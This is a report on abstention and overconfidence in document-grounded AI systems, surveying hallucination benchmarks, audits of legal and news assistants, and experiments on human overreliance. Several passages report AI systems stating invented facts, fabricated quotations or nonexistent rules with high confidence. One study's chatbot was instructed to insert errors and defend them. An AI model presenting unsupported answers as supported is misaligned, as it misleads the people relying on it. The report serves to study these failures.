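# Why AI systems that answer from documents must be able to decline: overconfidence, unsupported answers and abstention

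## What does it mean for a system to answer from documents, and to abstain?

A text-grounded system is an AI program that answers questions from a given set of documents, such as a company handbook, the files of a legal case or web pages that a search engine has just fetched. When the documents do not contain the answer, the system can decline to answer, which researchers call abstention, or it can produce an answer anyway, usually in the same fluent prose as its well-founded ones. Computer scientists study how to make such systems decline when they should. Psychology is also relevant, because the harm depends on what readers do with an unfounded answer.

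### A question about parental leave

Suppose a company's staff handbook has only one rule on paid parental leave, which gives full-time employees 16 weeks after a year of service. An employee asks the company's AI assistant how many weeks part-time staff get, but the handbook has no rule for them.

Many assistants of this type use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search step fetches passages and a language model writes its answer from them. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis and Perez, 2020) introduced the name and combined what a model retains from training with an outside collection that it can search. In the company's case, software first cuts the handbook into passages and indexes them. When the question comes in, the search step ranks the passages by how closely they match it and passes the best few to the model, along with the question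 and some instructions. All this text is the model's context. The model then writes the reply.

The search step returns its closest matches whether or not any of them holds the answer, so the full-time rule will probably rank first. The model also retains information from training, including what other companies' handbooks tend to grant. It would rely on that memory alone to answer a closed-book question, which comes without documents, but it can also use that memory to fill gaps in a RAG system.

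The assistant might reply that part-time employees get eight weeks. Nothing in the handbook supports that number, though half the leave for half the hours looks reasonable. An employee who plans around it shows overreliance, which means accepting an AI answer that is wrong or unsupported. The assistant might instead reply, "The handbook does not say." Or it might report the 16 weeks for full-time staff, add that it found no rule for part-timers, and suggest asking the personnel office. Most employees would want that last reply, but it is awkward to grade because the assistant should abstain on only some parts of the question. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) criticizes tests that score one answer per question for this reason.

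### True and supported

An answer is supported if a careful reader could derive it from the context, whether or not it is true. Suppose the assistant uses the handbook to tell a long-serving full-time employee that she gets 16 weeks. If she does, the answer is supported and true. If the company raised the allowance to 18 weeks last month and nobody updated the handbook, the same answer is supported but false. The assistant's invented answer of eight weeks for part-timers is unsupported. It is false if the personnel office grants ten weeks, but true if the office grants eight under an agreement missing from the handbook.

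An unsupported answer seems more likely to be true if the model could have learned it in training. In *Toward Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Enterprise Retail Workflows over Heterogeneous Data Sources* (2026), an automatic judge checked 16,800 answers against the evidence that each system had retrieved. It found 5,598 without full support, and only 148 of those, under 3%, were correct. By contrast, in *PageRecall* (2026), a test on published literature, 15 of 16 unsupported multiple-choice answers were right, compared with 22 of 25 supported ones. That sample is tiny, and it is easier to guess correctly in multiple choice. Still, a model may well remember published findings, while it has little chance of having seen a retailer's own data or a staff handbook. About a quarter of all the retail answers were wrong even though the retrieved evidence fully supported them.

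Researchers disagree about whether a true but unsupported statement is a fault. The fault is usually called hallucination, meaning a plausible statement by a model that is false or, in a text-grounded system, not supported by the context. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, thought that a summary of a news article may include background knowledge if the result is factual. However, they found that over 90% of the material the summarizers had added from outside the article was erroneous. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAGTruth*, applied a stricter standard to RAG systems. They labelled statements not mentioned in the context as hallucinations even where they might be true, partly because a model's memory can be out of date. They gave such statements an extra tag so that others could apply a looser standard. The strict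 standard makes sense for a question about an employer's own rules, because the employee wants to know what this company grants and can check an answer only if a passage supports it.

An unsupported answer can contradict the context or add to it. The assistant would contradict the context if it wrote that full-time staff get 12 weeks, and it adds to the context when it says part-timers get eight. Maynez and colleagues call these intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations, while Niu and colleagues call them conflict and baseless information. Niu and colleagues had annotators mark every such stretch in nearly 18,000 responses from six language models, and additions far outnumbered contradictions, especially in question answering. *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* (2026) reports 2,349 characters of conflicting text and 28,986 of baseless text in question-answering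 responses from the same collection. Additions are also harder for readers to catch. Anyone who opens the cited page can spot a contradiction, but catching an addition requires establishing that something is absent, which may mean reading the whole handbook.

### Degrees of support

In *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations*, Sarkar, Poelitz and Kewenig (2026) argue that treating support as a matter of yes or no is too blunt. They gave four commercial systems a report on a fictional company, Acme, and asked for its quarterly revenue. One system repeated the figure of $847.2 million word for word, another rounded it, and another reworded the sentence in a way that treated "revenue" and "total revenue" as the same thing. The report supported all the answers, but in different ways. A system asked whether Acme is doing well must also choose its own standard for doing well.

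Sarkar and colleagues propose a taxonomy of the ways a source can support a statement. Their candidate classes are direct quotation, paraphrase, deduction, induction and support that depends on extra assumptions. In the handbook example, "16 weeks of paid parental leave" is a quotation and "about four months" is a loose paraphrase. Telling a full-time employee with six months of service that she does not qualify yet is a deduction. Saying that part-timers get eight weeks would require assuming that leave shrinks in proportion to hours, and nothing in the handbook supports that assumption. Sarkar and colleagues have not built or tested the taxonomy, and they acknowledge that almost any inference can be described as resting on some unstated premise, so the class of assumption-dependent support could absorb the others.

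An assistant could also conclude that part-time staff get no paid leave, because the handbook lists none for them. *When Absence Is Evidence* (2026) connects this inference to an old distinction in database research. A closed-world assumption treats missing facts as false, while an open-world assumption treats them as unknown. If the handbook stated that its list of entitlements was complete, "none" would be a supported answer. Otherwise it is another invention, arguably worse than "eight weeks", because an employee who believes it may never ask about leave.

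Even trained people find it hard to judge whether a source supports a statement. In Niu and colleagues' study, two independent annotators agreed on 91.8% of whole responses but on only 78.8% of the individual stretches of text. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) compared a refined set of labels with the originals and found at least one unsupported stretch in 676 responses originally labeled clean. Of the 3,540 newly marked stretches, 39% were generalizations that went beyond the source and 18% were inferences stated as fact. Any published rate of unsupported answers therefore depends somewhat on how strict the graders were.

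### Confidence, and declining to answer

A system also conveys its confidence in an answer, through wording or an attached number. Calibration is how closely that confidence matches the share of answers that are correct. If a well-calibrated system marks 200 answers as 90% certain, about 180 of them should be right. Overconfidence means expressing more confidence than the system's accuracy justifies. In *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) deliberately damaged questions or their supporting text, then asked the leading models of the time to give a confidence level with each reply. More than 73% of the replies had the maximum confidence level, while accuracy was between 40% and 69%.

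Abstention, in the narrow sense, is declining to answer because knowledge or evidence is lacking. Two measures describe a system that can abstain: coverage, the share of questions it answers, and selective risk, the share of those answers that are wrong. If the assistant receives 100 questions, answers 80 and gets 8 of those wrong, its coverage is 80% and its selective risk is 10%. If the handbook contained the answers to five of the 20 questions it declined, those five are cases of over-abstention.

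The idea is much older than language models. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, designed a machine for reading worn or badly printed characters. It had one channel for each character and a "rejection channel", which it used according to a rule based on how bad the designer rated each possible outcome. Work on this reject option has continued since. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, distinguish ambiguity rejection, where the model cannot reliably tell the possible outputs apart (a smudge between O and Q), from novelty rejection, where the input resembles nothing in the training data. Neither quite fits the parental leave question, because the question is clear and ordinary and the problem lies in how it relates to the text.

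Reading-comprehension research has studied that relation. In the original SQuAD, a Stanford University test in which a system finds the answer to a question in a paragraph, the paragraph always contained the answer, so a system could do well by picking whatever phrase looked most related. For SQuAD 2.0, presented in *Know What You Don't Know*, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) paid crowdworkers to write 53,775 questions that could not be answered from the paragraph. Each question was on topic, and each paragraph contained a plausible wrong answer of the right type. For example, one question asks for the name of a 1937 treaty on whaling, which the paragraph mentions but does not name. The plausible wrong answer is the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940, which appears in the same paragraph, much like the 16 weeks in the handbook.

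The best system tested had scored 85.8 on the old test in F1, which measures word overlap with the reference answers. On the new test it scored 66.3, while people scored 89.5 and a program that always abstains scored 48.9. For both people and machines, roughly half of the wrong answers to unanswerable questions were exactly the planted decoy. The systems of 2018 are long obsolete, but the figures show how much their apparent reading skill depended on the guarantee that the text contained an answer.

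### What counts as abstaining

Chatbots widened the subject again, because they also decline to answer for reasons unrelated to evidence. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) groups the research into three perspectives. The query perspective concerns whether anyone could answer the question as worded, with the context supplied. The model knowledge perspective concerns whether this particular model is likely to answer correctly, and the human values perspective concerns whether an answer would compromise safety, privacy, fairness or similar values.

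They also express the scheme as a formula. For a question x and a draft answer y, let a(x) be the degree to which the question is answerable, c(x, y) the model's confidence in the draft, and h the fit with human values, each between 0 and 1. The system abstains fully if any of the three is 0 and answers fully if all are 1. For other values, the designer chooses a rule for combining them. The parental leave question has a low a(x) because the context is insufficient, but c(x, y) may still be high if the model assigns a high probability to "eight weeks".

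Wen and colleagues count a good deal as abstention, including expressions of uncertainty and refusals on grounds of harm. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, leave safety refusals aside but include caveats and partial answers, and the grader in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) also accepts requests for clarification. So two studies can report abstention rates for the same model that mean different things. For text-grounded systems it pays to keep the behaviours apart:

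- A safety refusal withholds an answer that the model could give, such as instructions for picking the lock on a front door. In small models the two behaviours do partly overlap internally: Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, found that adjusting the internal signal for one kind of declining also shifted the others.
- Hedging lowers the stated confidence and gives the answer anyway. "Part-time staff probably get eight weeks" still puts the number in the employee's head.
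- A request for clarification helps when the missing information is with the person asking. No clarification from the employee will produce a rule that the handbook lacks.

### Reasons to abstain

In the handbook example, the evidence is missing. Evidence can also conflict, as when one chapter grants 16 weeks of leave and an appendix grants 14. A question may rest on a false premise ("How do I claim my 20 weeks?"), in which case a useful reply corrects the premise. A question can also be ambiguous. "How much leave do I get?" could refer to parental, sick or annual leave. In a higher-stakes example from Kirichenko and colleagues, an owner asks how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't mention the dog's weight. Muhamed and colleagues add questions that need finer detail than the text provides, such as a city's average income when the text gives only two salaries, and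 questions that ask for a subjective judgment when the text contains only facts.

Evidence can be missing for two reasons that look the same to the model. The handbook may have no rule for part-timers, or it may have one that the search step failed to fetch. The second cause is common. *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels* (2026) reports that failed retrieval accounted for 50 to 74% of the unanswerable questions that researchers examined in TyDi QA, a multilingual collection of questions. An assistant that has seen five passages therefore overstates its case if it replies that the handbook doesn't cover the question. "I found no rule for part-time staff in the passages I searched" is accurate, and it lets the employee know that looking further may be worthwhile.

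True gaps are common too, even when the questions are reasonable. For *Question Answering for Privacy Policies* (2019), legal experts reviewed 573 questions that companies' privacy policies left unanswered. Of the relevant and clearly worded ones, 95.7% concerned something that one could reasonably expect a privacy policy to cover. The part-time employee's question is also sensible, and whoever wrote the handbook should have addressed it.

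## How often do systems answer when the documents do not support the answer?

Published rates range from under 10% to over 80%, largely because researchers count different things. Some ask a tool ordinary questions and count the answers that contain an unsupported statement. Others remove the evidence and count how often the system answers anyway, which usually produces much higher rates.

### A reporting task over 300 documents

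Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, tested three widely used tools, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Google's NotebookLM, on the kind of document search that journalists do. They collected 300 documents about the effort to ban TikTok in the United States: 150 news articles, 145 legal documents and five academic papers. Their five questions ranged from a broad one about the main arguments for a ban to a narrow one about testimony and data in particular court cases. They asked each tool every question with 10, 100 and 300 documents loaded, except that ChatGPT accepted no more than 100. This produced 40 responses, which one of the researchers checked sentence by sentence.

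Twelve of the 40 responses (30%) contained at least one hallucination, meaning an unsupported statement. The rate was 40% for both ChatGPT and Gemini and 13% for NotebookLM, which retrieves passages and attaches citations to its statements. Hagar and colleagues credit the citations for the difference, though they call their findings directional. They may be right, but the three tools differ in so many other ways that the study cannot isolate the effect of citations, and NotebookLM's 13% is only two responses out of 15.

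They describe most of the errors as interpretive overconfidence. The tools invented descriptions of the documents, such as that an article was "written for a general audience". They also dropped attributions, presenting a senator's opinion at a hearing as a plain statement about the dangers of TikTok. A handbook assistant would make a similar error if it added a reason the handbook doesn't give, such as that the company offers parental leave to keep experienced staff.

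The results mostly support this description, but the conclusion that models "don't invent facts" is too strong. Several errors involved fabricated quotations, and in one response ChatGPT presented the ban as American retaliation for Chinese policy, an idea that does not appear in the document it cited. Nearly all the errors fell into the "miscellaneous" class of the scheme the researchers had borrowed, and they do not report how many were interpretive.

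The collection covered the topics of all these questions. A tool that reliably declined unanswerable questions could therefore still make most of these errors, because they came from a sentence added to an otherwise supported answer.

### Legal research tools

LexisNexis advertised its AI product as offering "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) tested such claims by legal publishers with more than 200 legal queries. The researchers registered the queries in advance so that they could not pick convenient ones afterwards. The audit, published in the *Journal of Empirical Legal Studies* in 2025, covered Lexis+ AI, two Thomson Reuters products (Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI) and, for comparison, GPT-4.

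A response counted as hallucinated if it contained incorrect information or wrongly asserted that a source supported a statement. This definition also covers some answers that the documents do support, such as one that faithfully repeats an overruled case. The legal tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries, less often than GPT-4. Westlaw's tool did worst of the legal tools, and in one answer it described a paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules that does not exist.

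Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete responses to more than 60% of the queries, either refusing to answer or failing to support its claims with proper citations. It also hallucinated on at least 17% of the queries. This means more than four in ten of its complete responses contained a hallucination, even though the system often declined to answer.

In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues at Stanford University (2026) tested the same publishers' newer products, which compare laws across all 50 states. They asked 1,647 yes-or-no questions about state unemployment insurance and checked the answers against tables compiled by attorneys at the US Department of Labor. Westlaw AI was right 58% of the time and Lexis+ AI 64%.

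The two products made opposite errors. Westlaw AI answered yes 596 times where the official tables had no such law. When the question was whether a state may recover overpaid food stamps by deducting them from unemployment benefits, it named 21 states that were not in the tables, and only one of them had such a law. For the rest it had misread related rules, such as those on deducting child support. The handbook assistant makes the same mistake when it treats the full-time rule as an answer about part-timers. Lexis+ AI missed 71% of the laws it should have found. Because it returns a list of states, a lawyer who does not see Alabama there will probably conclude that Alabama has no such law, when in fact the search missed it.

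The official tables were incomplete. Afane and colleagues also tested STARA, a research tool that some of them had helped to build, and 135 of its 181 apparent false positives were real laws that the attorneys had missed. But on the three questions for which the researchers checked Westlaw AI's extra findings, only 5 of 47 were valid. Westlaw AI was at a disadvantage because its 300-character limit on queries forced the researchers to cut the background they gave it.

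In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) tested eight systems, which paired two search methods with four language models, on 317 questions about the European Union's data protection law (the GDPR) and Luxembourg's civil code. They broke each answer into separate claims and counted the answer as hallucinated if the evidence contradicted or failed to support even one claim. Hallucination rates ranged from 8% to 48%, and most hallucinated answers had only one such claim.

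GPT-5 with a keyword search had the 8% rate, on questions about the civil code. When a legal expert wrote new questions about that code, the system's rate rose to 34%. Das and colleagues took the new results as confirming the old ones, because systems built on GPT models again mostly did better than those built on a small Llama model. For a law firm that wants to know how many answers will be faulty, the rise from 8% to 34% matters more than the ranking.

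Some questions rested on false premises. One in the original set asked how the GDPR requires companies to submit their assessments to a public registry, although the GDPR has no such requirement. The fresh set had more such questions. On the fresh set's GDPR questions, GPT-5 with keyword search hallucinated in 31% of its answers to false-premise questions and 16% of those to general research questions.

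### News assistants

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, coordinated a much larger audit, reported in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In May and June 2025, journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 common questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They rated 2,709 responses for accuracy, sourcing, context, editorializing and the separation of opinion from fact.

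They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the responses. Significant sourcing problems appeared in 31%, including claims that the cited source did not support and sources that were missing or unverifiable. Gemini had such problems in 72% of its responses and the other assistants in 15% to 24%. Gemini quoted a satirical Radio France segment as if it were news when asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, and linked to a video from *The Telegraph* that contained none of the information.

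The assistants refused 17 of 3,113 questions, or 0.5%, counting extra questions that individual broadcasters added. In an earlier round run by the BBC alone, they had refused 3%. Over the same period, the share of BBC-rated responses with significant problems fell from 51% to 37%, so the assistants improved without refusing a larger share of questions.

The study's design may have raised the error rates. The questions included an instruction to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which may have encouraged the assistants to credit a broadcaster with something it had not reported. The journalists were also judging how the assistants had treated their own employers' work, which may also have raised the rates. Neither feature explains why the assistants almost never declined to answer. Even excluding sourcing problems, nearly half of the responses about the death toll of the Myanmar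 earthquake had a significant problem. The news was changing quickly, and an assistant could reasonably have replied that it had no reliable current figure.

### Tests that remove the answer

An audit of ordinary questions cannot measure abstention well, because nobody knows in advance which questions the system should decline. Researchers therefore start with a question that the documents answer, then delete the answer from the documents.

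*When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 500 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance examinations, with the correct option replaced by "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-4o chose that option most often, in 38.2% of cases. GPT-5 had been the most accurate model on the intact questions, and its average stated confidence was lower than GPT-4o's (69% against 86%). It also gave wrong answers with high confidence less than half as often. Even so, it chose the "Insufficient information" option in only 19.2% of cases.

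However, the setup is flawed because deleting the right option does not remove any information from the question. A model that can identify the right drug can also detect that it is missing from the list, so it needs an option meaning "none of these" rather than "insufficient information". Some of the failures, perhaps especially those of a knowledgeable model like GPT-5, may come from this mismatch. The models also received no documents, so the study tests how they respond to a defective list of options more than how they respond when a text does not contain the answer.

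Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, used a better-worded option and newer models. Each test item is a passage from an American court opinion that cites an earlier case, with the summary of that case's holding blanked out. The model must pick the right holding from five candidates. Demir added a sixth option, that none of the listed holdings was right. In 1,670 of the 5,314 items, he made that option true by replacing the correct holding with a similar one from another case.

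Six text-generating models still picked a holding in 38% to 86% of the altered items. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the lowest rate and the old GPT-4o-mini the highest, but newer models were not reliably better: GPT-6 Luna picked a holding in 67% of cases and Claude Haiku 5.5 in 81%. Demir also tested four "decision models", which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. Their rates ran from 30% to 61%, and the most cautious of them also declined to answer many items that did have a correct holding. All six text-generating models were inexpensive, and those that can reason step by step used their lowest reasoning settings above none, so the strongest models of 2026 might do considerably better.

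Multiple choice has a further weakness, which is that a list of options invites a pick. Foo, Prasad and Khoo (2025), in *Know Or Not*, devised a method that avoids it and works on any collection of texts. Applied to the staff handbook, it would go like this:

1. A language model splits the handbook into single facts, such as "full-time employees get 16 weeks of paid parental leave after a year of service".
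2. It writes one question and one answer for each fact.
3. Software discards questions that resemble each other too closely, so that no remaining fact should give away the answer to another question.
4. The system under test gets each question along with material from the rest of the collection, but without the fact that answers it. The right response is to abstain.
5. Another language model judges whether the system abstained, and people check a sample of its judgments.

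Foo and colleagues applied the method to Singapore government guidance on immigration, pensions, health insurance and driving, with GPT-4o answering. When the model received the rest of the collection, or the five most similar entries from it, it abstained between 27% and 61% of the time. The highest rate came from combining a short retrieved context with a strict instruction to rely only on that context, and even then GPT-4o answered about four in ten questions whose answers were missing. Across the setups, the judge rated only 23% to 33% of the attempted answers as even partly correct.

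The method's weak point is its third step. Two facts can look different and still be connected, so a careful reader might sometimes derive the "missing" answer from what remains. The method would then score a good answer as a failure. The low accuracy of the answers suggests that this did not happen often here.

### Abstention on closed-book questions

Models' willingness to abstain has changed a great deal on questions that come without documents. The best record of this is AA-Omniscience, a test run by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which had 6,000 hard factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Models had no access to documents or search and were told to answer only if confident. A grading model sorted each response into correct, partly correct,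 incorrect or not attempted.

The test's hallucination rate is the number of incorrect answers divided by all responses that were not correct:

hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model does not answer correctly. A model that answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrongly on the other ten has an accuracy of 90% and a hallucination rate of 100%. A model that answers ten correctly and declines the other 90 has a hallucination rate of 0%. The main score, the Omniscience Index, is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, so a model that declined every question would score 0.

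At the launch in November 2025, that silent model would have ranked fourth among the 36 tested. GPT-5 had one of the two highest accuracies, 39%, but a hallucination rate of 81%. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate, 26%, but an accuracy of only 16%. The table converts the published figures into outcomes per 100 questions, and its last column gives the approximate selective risk, ignoring partly correct answers. The hallucination rate for Claude 4.1 Opus comes from the launch announcement, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), and the 2026 rows come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), as it stood in November.

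| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Declined or partly correct | Hallucination rate | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high), 2025 | 39 | 49 | 12 | 81% | 56% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku, 2025 | 16 | 22 | 62 | 26% | 58% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus, 2025 | 36 | 31 | 33 | 48% | 46% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, 2026 | 68 | 22 | 10 | about 69% | 24% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, 2026 | 59 | 5 | 37 | 11% | 7% |

(Rounding means that a row may not add up to exactly 100.)

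GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Haiku have very different hallucination rates, but each was wrong more than half the time when it answered. Haiku declined far more questions and also gave far fewer correct answers. Anyone choosing a model by hallucination rate alone could miss this.

A year later, the lowest hallucination rate was 4%, from Gemini 4 Argon, down from 26% at the launch. The highest accuracy had risen from 39% to 68%, and the top score on the index from 4.8 to 54. The later figures come from version 1.1, introduced in October 2026, which dropped questions that had become too easy. Artificial Analysis notes that most models score lower on it as a result, so the gains in accuracy and on the index are probably larger than they look. The effect on hallucination rates is less clear, but a fall from 26% to 4% is too large for the change in questions alone to explain.

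Not every leading model changed in the same way. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, but when it did not answer correctly, it still gave a wrong answer rather than declining about two-thirds of the time. It is more reliable than GPT-5 was, mainly because it can answer more questions correctly.

### Why this does not settle the matter for documents

Unlike a closed-book question, which tests whether a model can tell what it knows, the question about part-time leave tests whether it can tell what the handbook says. A model might be rightly sure of what employers usually grant and still have no basis for telling this employee that she gets eight weeks. Even a model that judges its own memory well could make this mistake, because the answer depends on the handbook.

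Documents also supply plausible wrong answers, such as the 16 weeks for full-time staff, while the questions in AA-Omniscience come with none. The AA-Omniscience instructions warn models that abstaining is better than being wrong, whereas a company's instructions to its assistant may stress being helpful.

The available results suggest that a model can be good at abstaining when it answers from memory and poor at it when it answers from documents, or the reverse, though no study here ran the same current models on both kinds of test. Claude 4.5 Haiku was the most willing to abstain in the closed-book test of 2025, but Claude Haiku 5.5, a later model in the same line, chose a wrong holding in 81% of Demir's altered items. GPT-5 readily guessed from memory, yet it had some of the lowest rates of unsupported claims when Das and colleagues gave it legal texts. In Foo and colleagues' test, GPT-4o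 abstained on under 2% of the questions without documents and on 27% to 40% with them, under the same basic instruction. An employer would learn more about its own assistant by giving it a copy of the handbook with a few rules deleted and asking about those rules than by consulting a closed-book ranking.

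## Why do people rely on fluent answers that lack support?

An unsupported answer does little harm if its reader notices the problem and looks elsewhere. The argument for abstention assumes that readers often don't notice, because supported and unsupported answers read alike and checking takes more effort than most people will spend. It also assumes that they then rely on these answers to make decisions, such as how long to be away from work. Experiments support each part of this argument, but most used general-knowledge questions rather than questions about a supplied document, and several used questions that people or models were unusually likely to get wrong.

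### Judging an answer by how it reads

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) compared how well people and models could pick out the models' mistakes. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions, and GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The questions were chosen so that the model's confidence, calculated from its internal probabilities, ranged from low to high. Participants read each question with the model's answer and explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was correct. They could not see the model's confidence.

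The researchers scored both sets of estimates by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The models scored about 0.75 to 0.78, while people who read the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.6, only slightly better than guessing. On the multiple-choice questions, these readers also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy.

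In a second experiment, the models wrote explanations at three lengths, from a bare statement of about nine words to a paragraph of roughly 60 to 115 words. Longer explanations made participants more confident in the answer but no better at judging whether it was correct. The AUC was 0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 for the bare statements. An assistant that follows "eight weeks" with a paragraph on how the company supports new parents may gain trust the same way.

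These models are old, and the participants mostly lacked the knowledge to judge the answers and couldn't look anything up. Experts reading about their own field would probably do better. But the part-time employee is much like the participants, because she doesn't know the rule she is asking about.

Explanations can lead people to rely more on wrong answers. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 American adults eight yes-or-no factual questions, each with a response from a fictional assistant, Theta. Theta was right half the time, but participants didn't know this and got no feedback. Each response came with an explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither. The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta. The last column averages their accuracy over Theta's right and wrong responses.

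| Theta's response | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations made participants more likely to agree with Theta, the AI system, whether its answer was right or wrong. They also made participants more confident and less likely to want to ask a follow-up question.

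The 78.2% in the top row overstates Theta's influence. Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot study had answered correctly. Many participants would therefore have picked the wrong answer on their own, which also explains why Theta's bare wrong answers got more agreement than its bare right ones. The comparison between formats is more reliable, because the researchers assigned the formats to the questions at random.

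### Do people check?

Sources alone cut agreement with wrong answers by ten percentage points, but 189 of the 308 participants never opened one, and only 45 did so in all four tasks that offered them. When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a source gave the right answer only 37% of the time, even though the linked pages were real, relevant and mostly accurate. Those who didn't open one were right 24% of the time. Participants chose whether to click, so part of this difference may come from more careful people clicking more.

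An assistant can also replace checking that people would otherwise have done. In an earlier experiment, reported in *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any resources they liked. Participants without AI reported doing their own internet search for about 93% of their answers, and they got 74% right. Those who saw responses from a fictional AI search engine, which was wrong on half the questions, reported searching for only 19% of their answers and got 64% right. They also took longer, at 2.1 minutes per question compared with 1.6.

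That experiment also suggests that people overstate how much they check. Participants who saw AI responses said they had used their own reading of the linked sources for 64% to 72% of their answers, but they had opened a link for only 31% to 35%. Some may have counted reading the list of links as reading the sources. One participant assumed that the AI was right whenever a link's title gave the same answer.

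In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied people who had the relevant text in front of them. In one task, 77 participants summarized a 700-word scientific article with the help of a chatbot. The researchers instructed the chatbot to insert 11 errors and defend them if challenged. For example, where the article said that sneezing flushes out particulates, the chatbot said cells. Participants whose summaries kept few errors tended to scroll through the article first and later edit specific places, while those who kept many tended to skim and then paste in long passages.

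These are correlations, so they don't show that reading first would have helped the others. The researchers also chose the article's length and difficulty so that people would need the chatbot's help to finish in 15 minutes, which discouraged careful checking. But a 700-word article is far easier to check than a staff handbook, and the planted errors contradicted the text, unlike the invented "eight weeks".

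*You Always Get an Answer* (Kaate, Salminen and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment closest to the handbook case. It tested a system that uses survey data to create personas, fictional people who stand for groups of real customers. The 54 users asked the personas several questions, including one that the survey data could not answer. The system gave a plausible but incorrect answer to that question 52% of the time, and users accepted those answers 57% of the time. These rates imply that users believed an invented answer in about three in ten attempts at the unanswerable question.

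### What happens to "I don't know"

Without an assistant, the part-time employee might read the handbook, conclude that she doesn't know, and ask the personnel office. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether AI advice makes people less likely to conclude that they don't know. In five experiments with 3,132 participants in total, they asked the same six questions about visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could decline to answer any question.

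The researchers wanted the AI advice to be wrong, so they picked details that seldom appear in online text and used a model, Step 3.5 Flash, that got nearly all of them wrong. In experiment 1a, participants could send each question to the live model. It failed to respond to about 10% of requests, so from experiment 1b onward the researchers showed one of three stored responses to each question, chosen at random. Participants chose whether to see the advice, except in experiment 4, where it appeared automatically, as AI summaries do in many search engines.

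In experiments 2 to 4, the researchers told half the participants they would earn 10 cents for each correct answer, lose 10 cents for each wrong one and get nothing for declining. In experiments 3 and 4, a reminder of these terms appeared with every question. The table compares people with and without AI advice. The percentages are shares of all six questions, including those people declined.

| Experiment | Money at stake | "I don't know": without AI → with AI | Correct: without AI → with AI |
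|---|---|---|---|
| 1a (314 people) | No | 36% → 6% | not reported |
| 1b (310) | No | 44% → 3% | not reported |
| 2 (812) | No | 17% → 1% | 28% → 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% → 2% | 33% → 17% |
| 3 (843) | No | 32% → 2% | 28% → 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% → 8% | 27% → 16% |
| 4 (853) | No | 35% → 1% | 27% → 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% → 7% | 27% → 14% |

"I don't know" responses fell sharply in every experiment, with the largest drop in experiment 1b, from 44% to 3%. Across the groups with no money at stake in experiments 2 to 4, the share of correct answers dropped from 27.5% to 9.2%. People rated their confidence only in experiment 2. With no money at stake, the average rating was 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it.

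Coverage and selective risk, the measures introduced earlier for systems, can also describe people. In experiment 3, with no money at stake, participants without AI answered 68% of the questions and got 59% of those answers wrong. With AI, they answered 98% and got 89% of those wrong. They gave fewer correct answers in total with AI, so the advice must have replaced some answers they would have got right, as well as leading them to answer questions they would have skipped.

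In experiment 4, many people probably just copied the responses they saw. At least one of the 18 stored responses was correct according to the researchers' answer key, the one saying that the turtle in the film *Momo* is green. Someone who copied every response would therefore score at least 5.6% on average, and participants with no money at stake scored 7%.

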